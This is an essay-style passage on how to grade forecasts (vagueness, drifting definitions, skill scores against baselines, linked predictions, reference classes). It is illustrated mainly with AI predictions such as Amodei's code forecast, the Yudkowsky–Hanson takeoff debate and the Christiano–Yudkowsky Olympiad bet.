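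Counting every vague statement as a miss would remove the incentive to be vague, but it would also mark predictions as false when the grader can't tell whether they came true. It could also penalize honest approximation. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that most random statements about the future are false, so when graders misunderstand a prediction, the version they grade is probably false. Misunderstandings therefore lower a forecaster's score on average.

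The better reply to the objection is to leave vague statements out of the hit rate but publish how many there were. Readers can then calculate the lowest possible score by counting them all as misses, and the highest by counting them all as hits. Vague wording then makes a forecaster's score less informative instead of better. The first forecaster's score could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, while the second's is exactly 40%.

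The omissions hardly affect Kurzweil's hit rate. Luu left about eight of the 67 entries on the Wikipedia list ungraded, and the rate would be only 18% even if all eight had come true. The omissions matter far more for John Naisbitt, because Luu found only one concrete prediction in the part of *Megatrends* he read, and it was wrong. Naisbitt's hit rate is 0% if the vague statements are left out, but it could be almost anything if they are counted.

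## Definitions that change between prediction and grading

Vague wording gives a grader too much freedom from the start. But a prediction that is clear to the people who first hear it can also become disputable later. Definitional drift is a change in what people take a prediction's words to mean, after it is made and before it is graded.

The meaning of a prediction can change in three ways before anyone grades it. A term can change its meaning for everyone, as "artificial general intelligence" has. The forecaster can narrow the scope after the deadline, so that a claim about programming in general becomes a claim about one company. People can also reinterpret the prediction and disagree about what the forecaster was trying to predict.

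When a definition drifts between prediction and grading, the change helps the forecaster if the standard gets easier and hurts if it gets harder. Openly publishing a new estimate, as the AI Futures Project has done since its *AI 2027* scenario, isn't drift, because the old estimate remains on record and a grader can score both.

### Passing the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

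Turing was describing the progress he expected, but other people later turned his forecast into a pass mark. In 2014 the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and patchy knowledge.

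In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a much harder version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges and rank at least as high as two of the people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, reported a five-minute version of the test. Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. Even the lower figure is higher than the 2014 chatbot's, though a perfect imitation would score 50%. Turing's forecast therefore came true about 14 years late by the organizers'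 standard, and about 25 years late if the machine has to do as well as a person. Kurzweil's bet remains open because it requires a two-hour test.

### Artificial general intelligence

The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has changed more. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A machine that did 60% of paid work better than people, and the rest badly, might satisfy OpenAI's definition but not Gubrud's.

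Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, tried to remove the ambiguity by listing tests. In its 2020 question about "weakly general" AI, forecasters predict when a single system will pass a modest Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A companion question requires a two-hour Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car. The easier question allows the system fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. That was a sensible precaution against memorization in 2020, but it is almost impossible to check for models trained on much of the public internet.

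People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that it has. They didn't require a system to beat the best human at everything, since no individual person can do that either. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI". His standard is a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he thinks everyone in Washington would know if one existed.

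Such disagreements can make a failed forecast look correct. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive in 2025, or at least within two years. He could claim to have been right under Chen's definition, but that definition is easier to meet than his own.

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording matters even when nobody has changed it. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. They asked some when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than workers, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The second date is 69 years later, though it should be no later than the first, because occupations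 consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. If full automation hadn't arrived by 2060, a grader could say either that researchers had predicted it too early or that it wasn't due for another 56 years, depending on the question used.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's prediction about programming is a clear case of narrowed scope. At the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

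He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic, but listeners reasonably took him to mean code in general. Business Insider, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), reported that AI could soon be writing "all of the code in our software".

The deadline for Amodei's 90% prediction passed in September 2025. That month he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". The press dropped that qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* applies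 the figure to the whole company in its headline, but to "most teams" in its text.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, also from October 2025, charitably assumes that Amodei meant only Anthropic and still concludes that he was probably wrong. Its estimates rest partly on private conversations with employees. The Information applied the broader reading, that he meant the whole industry, by asking Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude. Claude estimated the industry's figures from surveys and gave the forecast an F. This is weak evidence, but the forecast could be right only if Claude's figures were far too low.

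| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code reaching production, whole industry | 20–25% | Miss |
| All code, whole industry | About 40% | Miss |
| Code merged into shared projects at Anthropic | About 50% | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts used once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Arguable |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Hit |

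In February 2026 Amodei told the podcast that AI had written 90% of the lines "at least at some places". That narrower claim was already true before he made the forecast. In early March 2025 Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator said AI had written about 95% of the code at a quarter of its newest companies. Amodei's claim therefore deserves no more credit than Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear.

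Shifting definitions have also counted against Amodei. Critics often drop the word "may" from the second half of his forecast and treat it as a firm prediction that AI would write all code within a year. He also complains that people thought he was wrong because companies hadn't dismissed 90% of their engineers, which he had not predicted. In the podcast, he calls the share of lines written by AI a "very weak criterion" and places several stages between it and mass unemployment, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish.

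In its analysis, Redwood Research reads Amodei's forecast as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. If the forecast failed, its squared error is 0.65², or about 0.42. The writer also guesses that they would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit". A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happened, so the writer must have put the chance of failure a little above 70%, compared with Amodei's 35%. But the writer hadn't published a probability beforehand, so hindsight may have influenced this figure.

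The forecast looked better a few months later, at least for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of its programming tool Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". This roughly fits Redwood's estimate that a reasonable version of the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true. But Cherny did not say how the share was measured, and Redwood had judged a similar claim by another employee to be false only months earlier. In March, Daring Fireball, which had saved the forecast for a year expecting it to look foolish, concluded that Amodei was wrong only in oversimplifying.

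### Yudkowsky and Hanson on sudden takeoff

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long argument on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether AI would "go FOOM". Yudkowsky meant that a single AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else. He pictured a small team with a few deep insights producing "a brain in a box in a basement". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that, when Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but through many projects improving together and sharing what they learned.

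*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's posts, a 2011 debate and some later essays. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted in 2023, grades the book's incidental predictions. Using only this book limits cherry-picking and lets the reviewer compare the two men on the same questions. For each prediction, the reviewer asks who would have been more surprised by later events, a reader who believed Yudkowsky or one who believed Hanson.

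| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Review's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-coded database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or emulations of human brains come first? | AI | Emulations, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standardized | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
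| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The disagreement about hardware is the clearest. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled roughly every six months, and improvements in those systems nearly always depended on it. Hanson was right that developers would adopt similar designs, since most now build on one type of neural network, the transformer. But he didn't predict modern AI either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position as less relevant than in 2008 because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation.

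Overall, the review gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky has said that he himself did better, partly because of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without studying any human games. He took this as evidence against Hanson's view that AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools, such as a Go program. Language models support Hanson's view on this point, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

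Yudkowsky also counts GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a success. He recalled arguing in the debate that people design cars without having a part of the brain for it, and said that GPT-3 was even simpler and more general than he had expected. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. The book does contain his claim that AI able to replace a scientist could also learn many other jobs, but that concerns how broad the AI's abilities are, not how simple its design is.

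Yudkowsky's claim that only about ten insights separated AI from human-level intelligence is harder to grade. The review favors Hanson if Yudkowsky meant that progress would come from a few breakthroughs, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, but it favors Yudkowsky if he meant that the design would be simple. Hanson's predictions may be hard to grade for the same reason, since one reader suspected that the review interprets some of them in ways Hanson wouldn't accept.

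Yudkowsky's main claim is still unresolved. No AI has gone from ordinary to overwhelming ability in a week, but his scenario assumed that an AI would first become very good at reprogramming itself. Progress toward that point already looks different from what he described, because it has been led by large companies with vast data centers. If a sudden leap eventually happens in one of those data centers, he will have been right about the speed but wrong that it would happen in a basement, and giving him full credit would mean changing his forecast.

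### Did MIRI expect AI to misunderstand human values?

A later dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI. In one of his parables, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the burning building she is trapped in, and the device granting the wish throws her out. When GPT-4 proved good at working out what people mean, some critics said MIRI had wrongly predicted that AI would never understand human values.

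Matthew Barnett makes a narrower argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He explicitly denies that MIRI expected AI to lack this understanding, and distinguishes three achievements:

- The AI understands what people value.
- People can specify those values in a form that lets them check how good any outcome is.
- The AI cares about those values and acts on them.

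Barnett says MIRI expected both specification and caring to be hard, and that GPT-4 shows specification is easier than MIRI thought. People can ask it whether an outcome is good, and it usually gives a sensible answer. He quotes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

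Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting human judgments. He said the parable was about how much detail people would have to get into an AI's preferences, and that this is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett hadn't made.

Both sides can quote MIRI's writing. One version of the abstract of Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* says that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which supports Barnett. Another version says that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them, which supports Yudkowsky.

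MIRI got the timing of one development wrong. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he answered "Well said." His colleague Rob Bensinger admits that neither of them expected AI to become so good at language so early, but denies that this changes the argument. He proposes imagining what Yudkowsky would have said in 2008 on hearing that AI would master language years before superintelligence, and thinks Yudkowsky wouldn't have replied that this solved a major part of the problem. This is a good test of what a prediction meant, but after the event the forecaster's friends and critics can only guess the answer.

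Barnett is right that MIRI presented specification as a serious difficulty, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4 has removed that difficulty. His essay describes the task as writing down a goal that an AI "can be optimized safely" for. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show that a powerful AI could safely pursue those answers as far as possible.

### Grading by wording or by purpose

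Graders can control drift in definitions by following Armstrong's rule of grading the wording as informed readers understood it at the time. They can also ask what purpose the prediction served and whether events supported the conclusion people drew from it.

| Prediction | By wording | By purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: AI will soon write 90% of code | Miss | Partly right: AI was taking over much of programming, but more slowly |
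| Yudkowsky, 2008: a small team with little hardware could build AI that goes FOOM | Looks wrong about the hardware | Open: one project might still leap ahead of the world |
| MIRI: specifying human values is hard | Disputed, because informed readers took it differently | Open: controlling a superintelligence may still be very hard |

The wording rule works well for the code forecast, because news reports from the time show how people understood it. It works less well for MIRI, because informed readers disagreed about what MIRI meant. The purpose rule identifies predictions that came true in wording but missed the point, but it can also keep a prediction from being graded as wrong after its details have failed, since almost any failed detail is compatible with some larger point.

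The two rules lead to opposite grades for a prediction Amodei made in 2023. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked him when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but he thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation, "could happen in two or three years". When Amodei returned in February 2026, Patel told him he had been right but that the result felt unsatisfying. Patel had expected such a model to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it couldn't.

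Patel judged Amodei's forecast correct as worded, but it was a miss when judged by Patel's purpose in asking. Patel also misremembered the wording slightly in Amodei's favor. He recalled Amodei saying that people "should expect" such systems, when Amodei had said only that they could happen.

Amodei should get the hit or not based on the wording. He had warned that the answer depended on the threshold, and the expectation about office work was Patel's. But the hit is little evidence of whether to trust Amodei on when AI will automate office work, because he didn't forecast that in the passage. Patel drew the practical lesson and next asked about video editing, a job he knew well. He wanted to know when an AI could learn on the job what a human editor picks up in six months, such as his and his audience's tastes.

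## Difficulty, baselines and linked predictions

Graders who agree on which predictions came true still need to consider how hard those predictions were. Meteorologists learned this from a dispute over tornado forecasts. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting twice a day whether there would be tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. As Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), G. K. Gilbert replied within two months, showing that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley.

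CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, gives the full count.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Gilbert said Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. The hit rate of a futurist or a mailing list also counts easy and hard predictions equally. If someone makes 50 bold predictions and gets ten right, their hit rate is 20%. If they add 150 correct predictions on the level of "computers will get faster", it rises to 80%.

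### The skill score

The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline, which is the performance of a rival or a simple rule on the same questions. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

The error can be the share of wrong answers or, if the forecaster gave probabilities, the Brier score. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

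Two hypothetical forecasters, Dana and Evan, each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether something will change. The baseline is to answer "no" every time. Dana's questions are easy, since only five of the changes happen. She misses all five and predicts five others that don't happen. Evan predicts a change on all of his questions, and 60 of the changes happen.

| | Right | Forecaster's errors | Baseline's errors | Skill |
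|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 10 | 5 | 1 − 10/5 = −1 |
| Evan | 60% | 40 | 60 | 1 − 40/60 = 0.33 |

Dana has the better hit rate, but her listeners would have done better by assuming that nothing would change. Although Evan was wrong four times as often, he told his listeners something they wouldn't otherwise have known.

Finley's skill score depends on the baseline. He made 95 errors, and always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51, so his skill against that rule is 1 − 95/51, or −0.86. Yet he warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the same number of random warnings would have caught about two. Against that random baseline, CAWCR gives him a skill of 0.36. A farmer with a storm cellar would rightly prefer Finley's forecasts to a rule that never warns anyone, but the error count doesn't reflect this because it treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm.

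Skill scores also need many questions. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, warns that these scores are unstable on small samples. On the three questions about OpenAI's risk levels, the median forecaster's Brier score of 0.2575 gives a skill of −0.03 against a constant forecast of 50%. If the fourth question had resolved, the skill would have been 0.07 or −0.13, depending on the answer.

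### Building a baseline decades later

Weather forecasters have two readily available baselines, the long-run average and the most recent observation. People scoring old technology predictions usually have to reconstruct what others would have predicted, and often they don't try. For example, the panel that graded Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's forecasts had no other forecasters' answers to compare them with.

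The best baseline is a rival who answered the same questions at about the same time, as Hanson did for Yudkowsky. Michio Kaku, Patrick Dixon and Ray Kurzweil published books of predictions within two years of each other, but they mostly predicted different things, so Luu's hit rates for them don't show who had the most foresight. Their predictions can be compared where their subjects overlap. According to Luu, Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, and Kurzweil expected computers to have switched from transistors to carbon nanotubes by 2019. Both were wrong, so neither scores better than the other, and a forecast of no change would have beaten both.

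Surveys are a fairer sample of opinion than a single rival's views, but few old ones exist, and their results can depend heavily on phrasing. Two wordings of the same question to AI researchers produced answers 69 years apart. Market prices would be even better, but hardly any markets on technology existed when the Extropians were writing. Traders also dislike tying up money for decades, so only a handful of people set long-range prices.

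That leaves simple rules that a scorer can apply to any date. The two obvious ones are "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", and they can give opposite answers. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman bet Bryan Caplan and Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok that the average global temperature in 2015–2029 would be more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. If nothing changed, Caplan would win. But the UN's climate panel had projected warming of 0.2°C per decade, which would make the second period 0.3°C warmer, six times the margin Bauman needed. Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), on Bauman's website, calculates that Caplan can now win only if 2026–2029 is on average about 1.24°C cooler than 2015–2025.

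Extrapolating trends is no safer as a general rule. Luu says Alvin Toffler had an "incredible knack" for calling a trend important just as it was about to stop. For example, in 1970 Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the top speed of human travel, which had risen from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. The result also depends on whose estimate of the trend the scorer uses. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life expectancy, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rate in the United States at about 0.2 years per year, and extrapolating that rate would have been much more accurate than Kurzweil's forecast.

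The choice between these two rules matters a great deal for recent AI forecasts. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI, and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026. One of them later explained on the bet's prediction market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that they hadn't been thinking carefully about the milestones, and that extrapolating past trends would have shown they were expected to lose "unless progress slows down by a lot". A community that predicted fast progress in those years scores very well against a baseline of "nothing changes", but against a baseline that extrapolates past test scores, it gets credit only for what the extrapolation would have missed.

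A scorer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can make the same forecaster look good or bad. Scorers can guard against this by choosing the baseline before grading anything and calculating it only from data that people had when the prediction was made.

### Difficulty judged in hindsight

Asking graders how hard each prediction was, as Arb did when it scored the science fiction writers, is a risky substitute for a baseline. The graders know what happened, and the hindsight bias that misled Fischhoff and Beyth's students can make an event seem to have been obvious all along.

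Judging difficulty in hindsight can distort a score even if every verdict of true or false is correct. Suppose a forecaster made 50 hard predictions and 20 of them (40%) came true. If graders decide that half of those hits were obvious after all, but still regard all 30 misses as hard, the "hard" category shrinks to ten hits and 30 misses, and the forecaster's rate on hard predictions falls to 25%. The bias can also raise the score, because a hit may look harder than it was to a grader who doesn't know that many magazines of the period were printing the same idea.

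Reactions from the time a prediction was made are better evidence of its difficulty. Kaku dismissed Kurzweil's "preposterous predictions" at the time, including vacations on Mars and the end of all disease, so at least one informed rival thought them improbable. A grader working 20 years later can't establish that by introspection. A scorer without such documents can ask people who don't know the outcome to estimate the chances, but this works only for obscure predictions.

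### Bryan Caplan's bets

Caplan's 23 wins in 23 settled bets show how far accuracy and boldness can diverge. When the record stood at 20–0, a writer at Econlib compared it to correctly calling 20 coin tosses in a row, which has odds of more than a million to one, and noted that most of the bets were close to even odds. The writer also argued that the record couldn't be dismissed like an unknown investor's winning streak, which luck alone would produce among tens of millions of investors.

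Two bettors can agree to even odds, however, on an event that is much likelier than 50%. If each of Caplan's bets really had a 50% chance, he would win all 23 about once in eight million tries. If each had a 95% chance, he would do it 31% of the time. In Econlib's *Why I Win* (2016), he attributes his record to "numeracy and normalcy" and advises betting against people who say that this time is different. A reader of Gelman's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* recalls someone in the 2016 election who took an even bet on Ted Cruz for the Republican nomination while 14 candidates were still in the race. Other readers suspect that the losers didn't believe in their odds and were paying a small sum to make a point.

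Caplan's skill therefore depends on the baseline more than almost anyone's. His opponents got all 23 bets wrong, so using them as the baseline gives him a skill of 1 − 0/23, the maximum. But if "nothing changes" would also have won every bet, using that rule as the baseline means dividing by zero, and no forecaster can show skill on questions that a simple rule answers perfectly.

In *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan concedes that a single bet proves little, but compares a betting record to a tennis ranking. Unlike bettors, however, ranked tennis players can't choose whom they face, and we don't know how many bets Caplan turned down.

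Caplan's record is still useful. Luu points out that even someone who knows nothing about the subject of a bet has good reason to favor the side Caplan takes. Luu also says that Caplan's method can never predict a big change until that change is very likely. Steve Yegge was right about half the time by Luu's strict count, but he gave his readers a much better picture of where software was going.

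A bet about AI shows how relying on base rates can fail. In early 2023, Caplan reported in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and equivalent to the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He cut his estimated chance of winning the bet to 10–15%.

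If Caplan's 95% is right, someone who bets against every new technology will win 19 times out of 20 and miss every technology that matters. Suppose a community backs 100 new technologies, giving each a 20% chance, and 20 of them succeed. Graded as yes-or-no predictions, they have a hit rate of only 20%, even though the community has found successes at four times the usual rate. Scoring the probabilities gives the community credit for this. Its Brier score is 0.16, while someone who gave each of these technologies the usual 5% would score 0.1825, so the community has a skill of 0.12. A loose community's bold guesses can be useful even when most of them fail, provided its members said they would probably fail.

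### Fifty predictions that count as three

All these scores become less reliable when the predictions are linked, meaning they tend to come true or fail together because they rest on the same assumption. Similarly, survey researchers learn less from asking two people in the same household whether they watch television than from asking two strangers.

Let n be the number of predictions and r the average correlation between them. A correlation of 0 means that the success of one tells us nothing about another, and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The effective number of independent predictions is

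n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If every pair of n predictions has correlation r, they give an estimate of the hit rate only as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent predictions would. With 50 predictions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 50 / 15.7, or about 3.2. When predictions are independent, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so the variance of the hit rate is proportional to 1/n. Linked predictions tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large.

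| Predictions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. If half of someone's predictions come true, learning of one success raises the chance of another from 50% to 65%. But adding predictions soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. Suppose a community got 40 out of 50 predictions right. If they were independent, the community's underlying success rate would probably be between about 69% and 91%. With an effective number of three, even a rate below 40% would be compatible with the result.

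The successes that Matthews credits to people who worried early about AI mostly follow from a single claim, that AI would advance quickly. If it did, test scores would rise, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and people who had staked their careers on AI would look wise. If progress had stalled in 2020, nearly all of these predictions would have failed together. The community deserves credit for the claim, which was unpopular and important, but 50 consequences of it shouldn't count as 50 separate successes. Barnett and Besiroglu bet on longer timelines, and their predictions were linked too. Under the terms set out in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they could be wrong about one milestone and still win. That gives them little protection, because a hard mathematics test, a broad knowledge test and a billion-dollar training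 run all depend on how fast the field is moving.

Critics have to discount linked failures in the same way. David Krieger predicted dense computers, cell-repairing robots and desktop factories. All three needed molecular assemblers, so their absence is close to one failure by the Extropians, not three. Many of Kurzweil's misses likewise come from his assumption that exponential growth would continue.

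The formula's weak point is r, which nobody can measure for a community like this, because AI has advanced quickly only once and we can't rerun the last 20 years to see which predictions fail together. The formula also assumes that every pair of predictions is about equally correlated. If the 50 predictions fell into five unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 only inside each group, the effective number would be 13.5. A scorer can at least group the predictions by the assumption behind them and report a result for each group. The most informative predictions are those that fast progress alone didn't settle, such as the ones Yudkowsky and Hanson made when they disagreed over whether AI projects would learn from one another.

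### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

When two people give probabilities for the same event, a scorer can use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first person gave to what happened divided by the probability the second person gave. Readers multiply this ratio by their earlier odds that the first person had the better understanding, and the result is their updated odds.

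Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether AI will transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. In November 2021 they looked for something they could check sooner and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under contest time limits, in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher figure in advance if he wanted more credit for being right, and after emailing him treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

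The deadline was slightly unclear because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued that his own wording was better because it was much more precise. He also admitted that he had said "<4%" early in the conversation, before he looked up old problems and medal thresholds.

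In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. One reader of Christiano's post doubted at first that this met the terms, but the market resolved "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

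| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (what happened) | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

A reader who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to understand AI progress should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67%, which is one bit of evidence. This is a small update for such a famous result because Yudkowsky also thought the result unlikely. Had he said 50%, the ratio would have been more than six to one in his favor, but if the result had not happened, it would have been nearly two to one against him. An admirer of Yudkowsky could double the two-to-one ratio by quoting Christiano's earlier forecast of 4%, but Christiano had replaced that number before they agreed on the terms.

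Yudkowsky and Christiano both did poorly against other baselines. Their Brier scores on the question are 0.71 and 0.85 respectively, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Soon after Christiano posted the terms in early 2022, a trader reported pushing the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% is 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky gave to what happened, a larger ratio than the one between his probability and Christiano's. The price is a rough baseline, since this was a play-money market and the same trader complained about having to lock up the stake for years. Still, it suggests that a scorer who compares only Yudkowsky and Christiano will overrate the winner.

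Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so he gave the result about as much weight as the arithmetic suggests. He also listed reasons for readers to give it less weight. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving had attracted little investment. One commenter thought an observer should favor Yudkowsky by only 1.05 to one.

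In a related forecast, Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems in 2025 and missed the sixth, which was the hardest under his rule. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so the forecast can't be included in the ratio, but Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

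Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted more questions but couldn't find any. Yudkowsky listed several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, but none would be settled soon. Ten independent questions that each favored Yudkowsky by two to one would have given a combined ratio of about 1,000 to one. Ten questions about how well AI would do at mathematics would have given much weaker evidence, because a single surprise about the pace of progress could have decided them all.

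## Reference classes: which part of a record is relevant

Most people who cite the Olympiad result, which favored Yudkowsky over Christiano by two to one, want to know whom to trust on some other question. They have to decide which past predictions resemble that question. A reference class is the set of past cases whose success rate someone uses to judge a new case. The same record can support very different conclusions depending on which class they choose.

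### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, and his doctor has to decide whether to send him there. Both statistics apply to him, but his chance of benefiting is at most 10% according to the first and 90% according to the second.

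Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if the doctor has reliable figures for them. If not, the rule doesn't determine which of the two wider groups to use.

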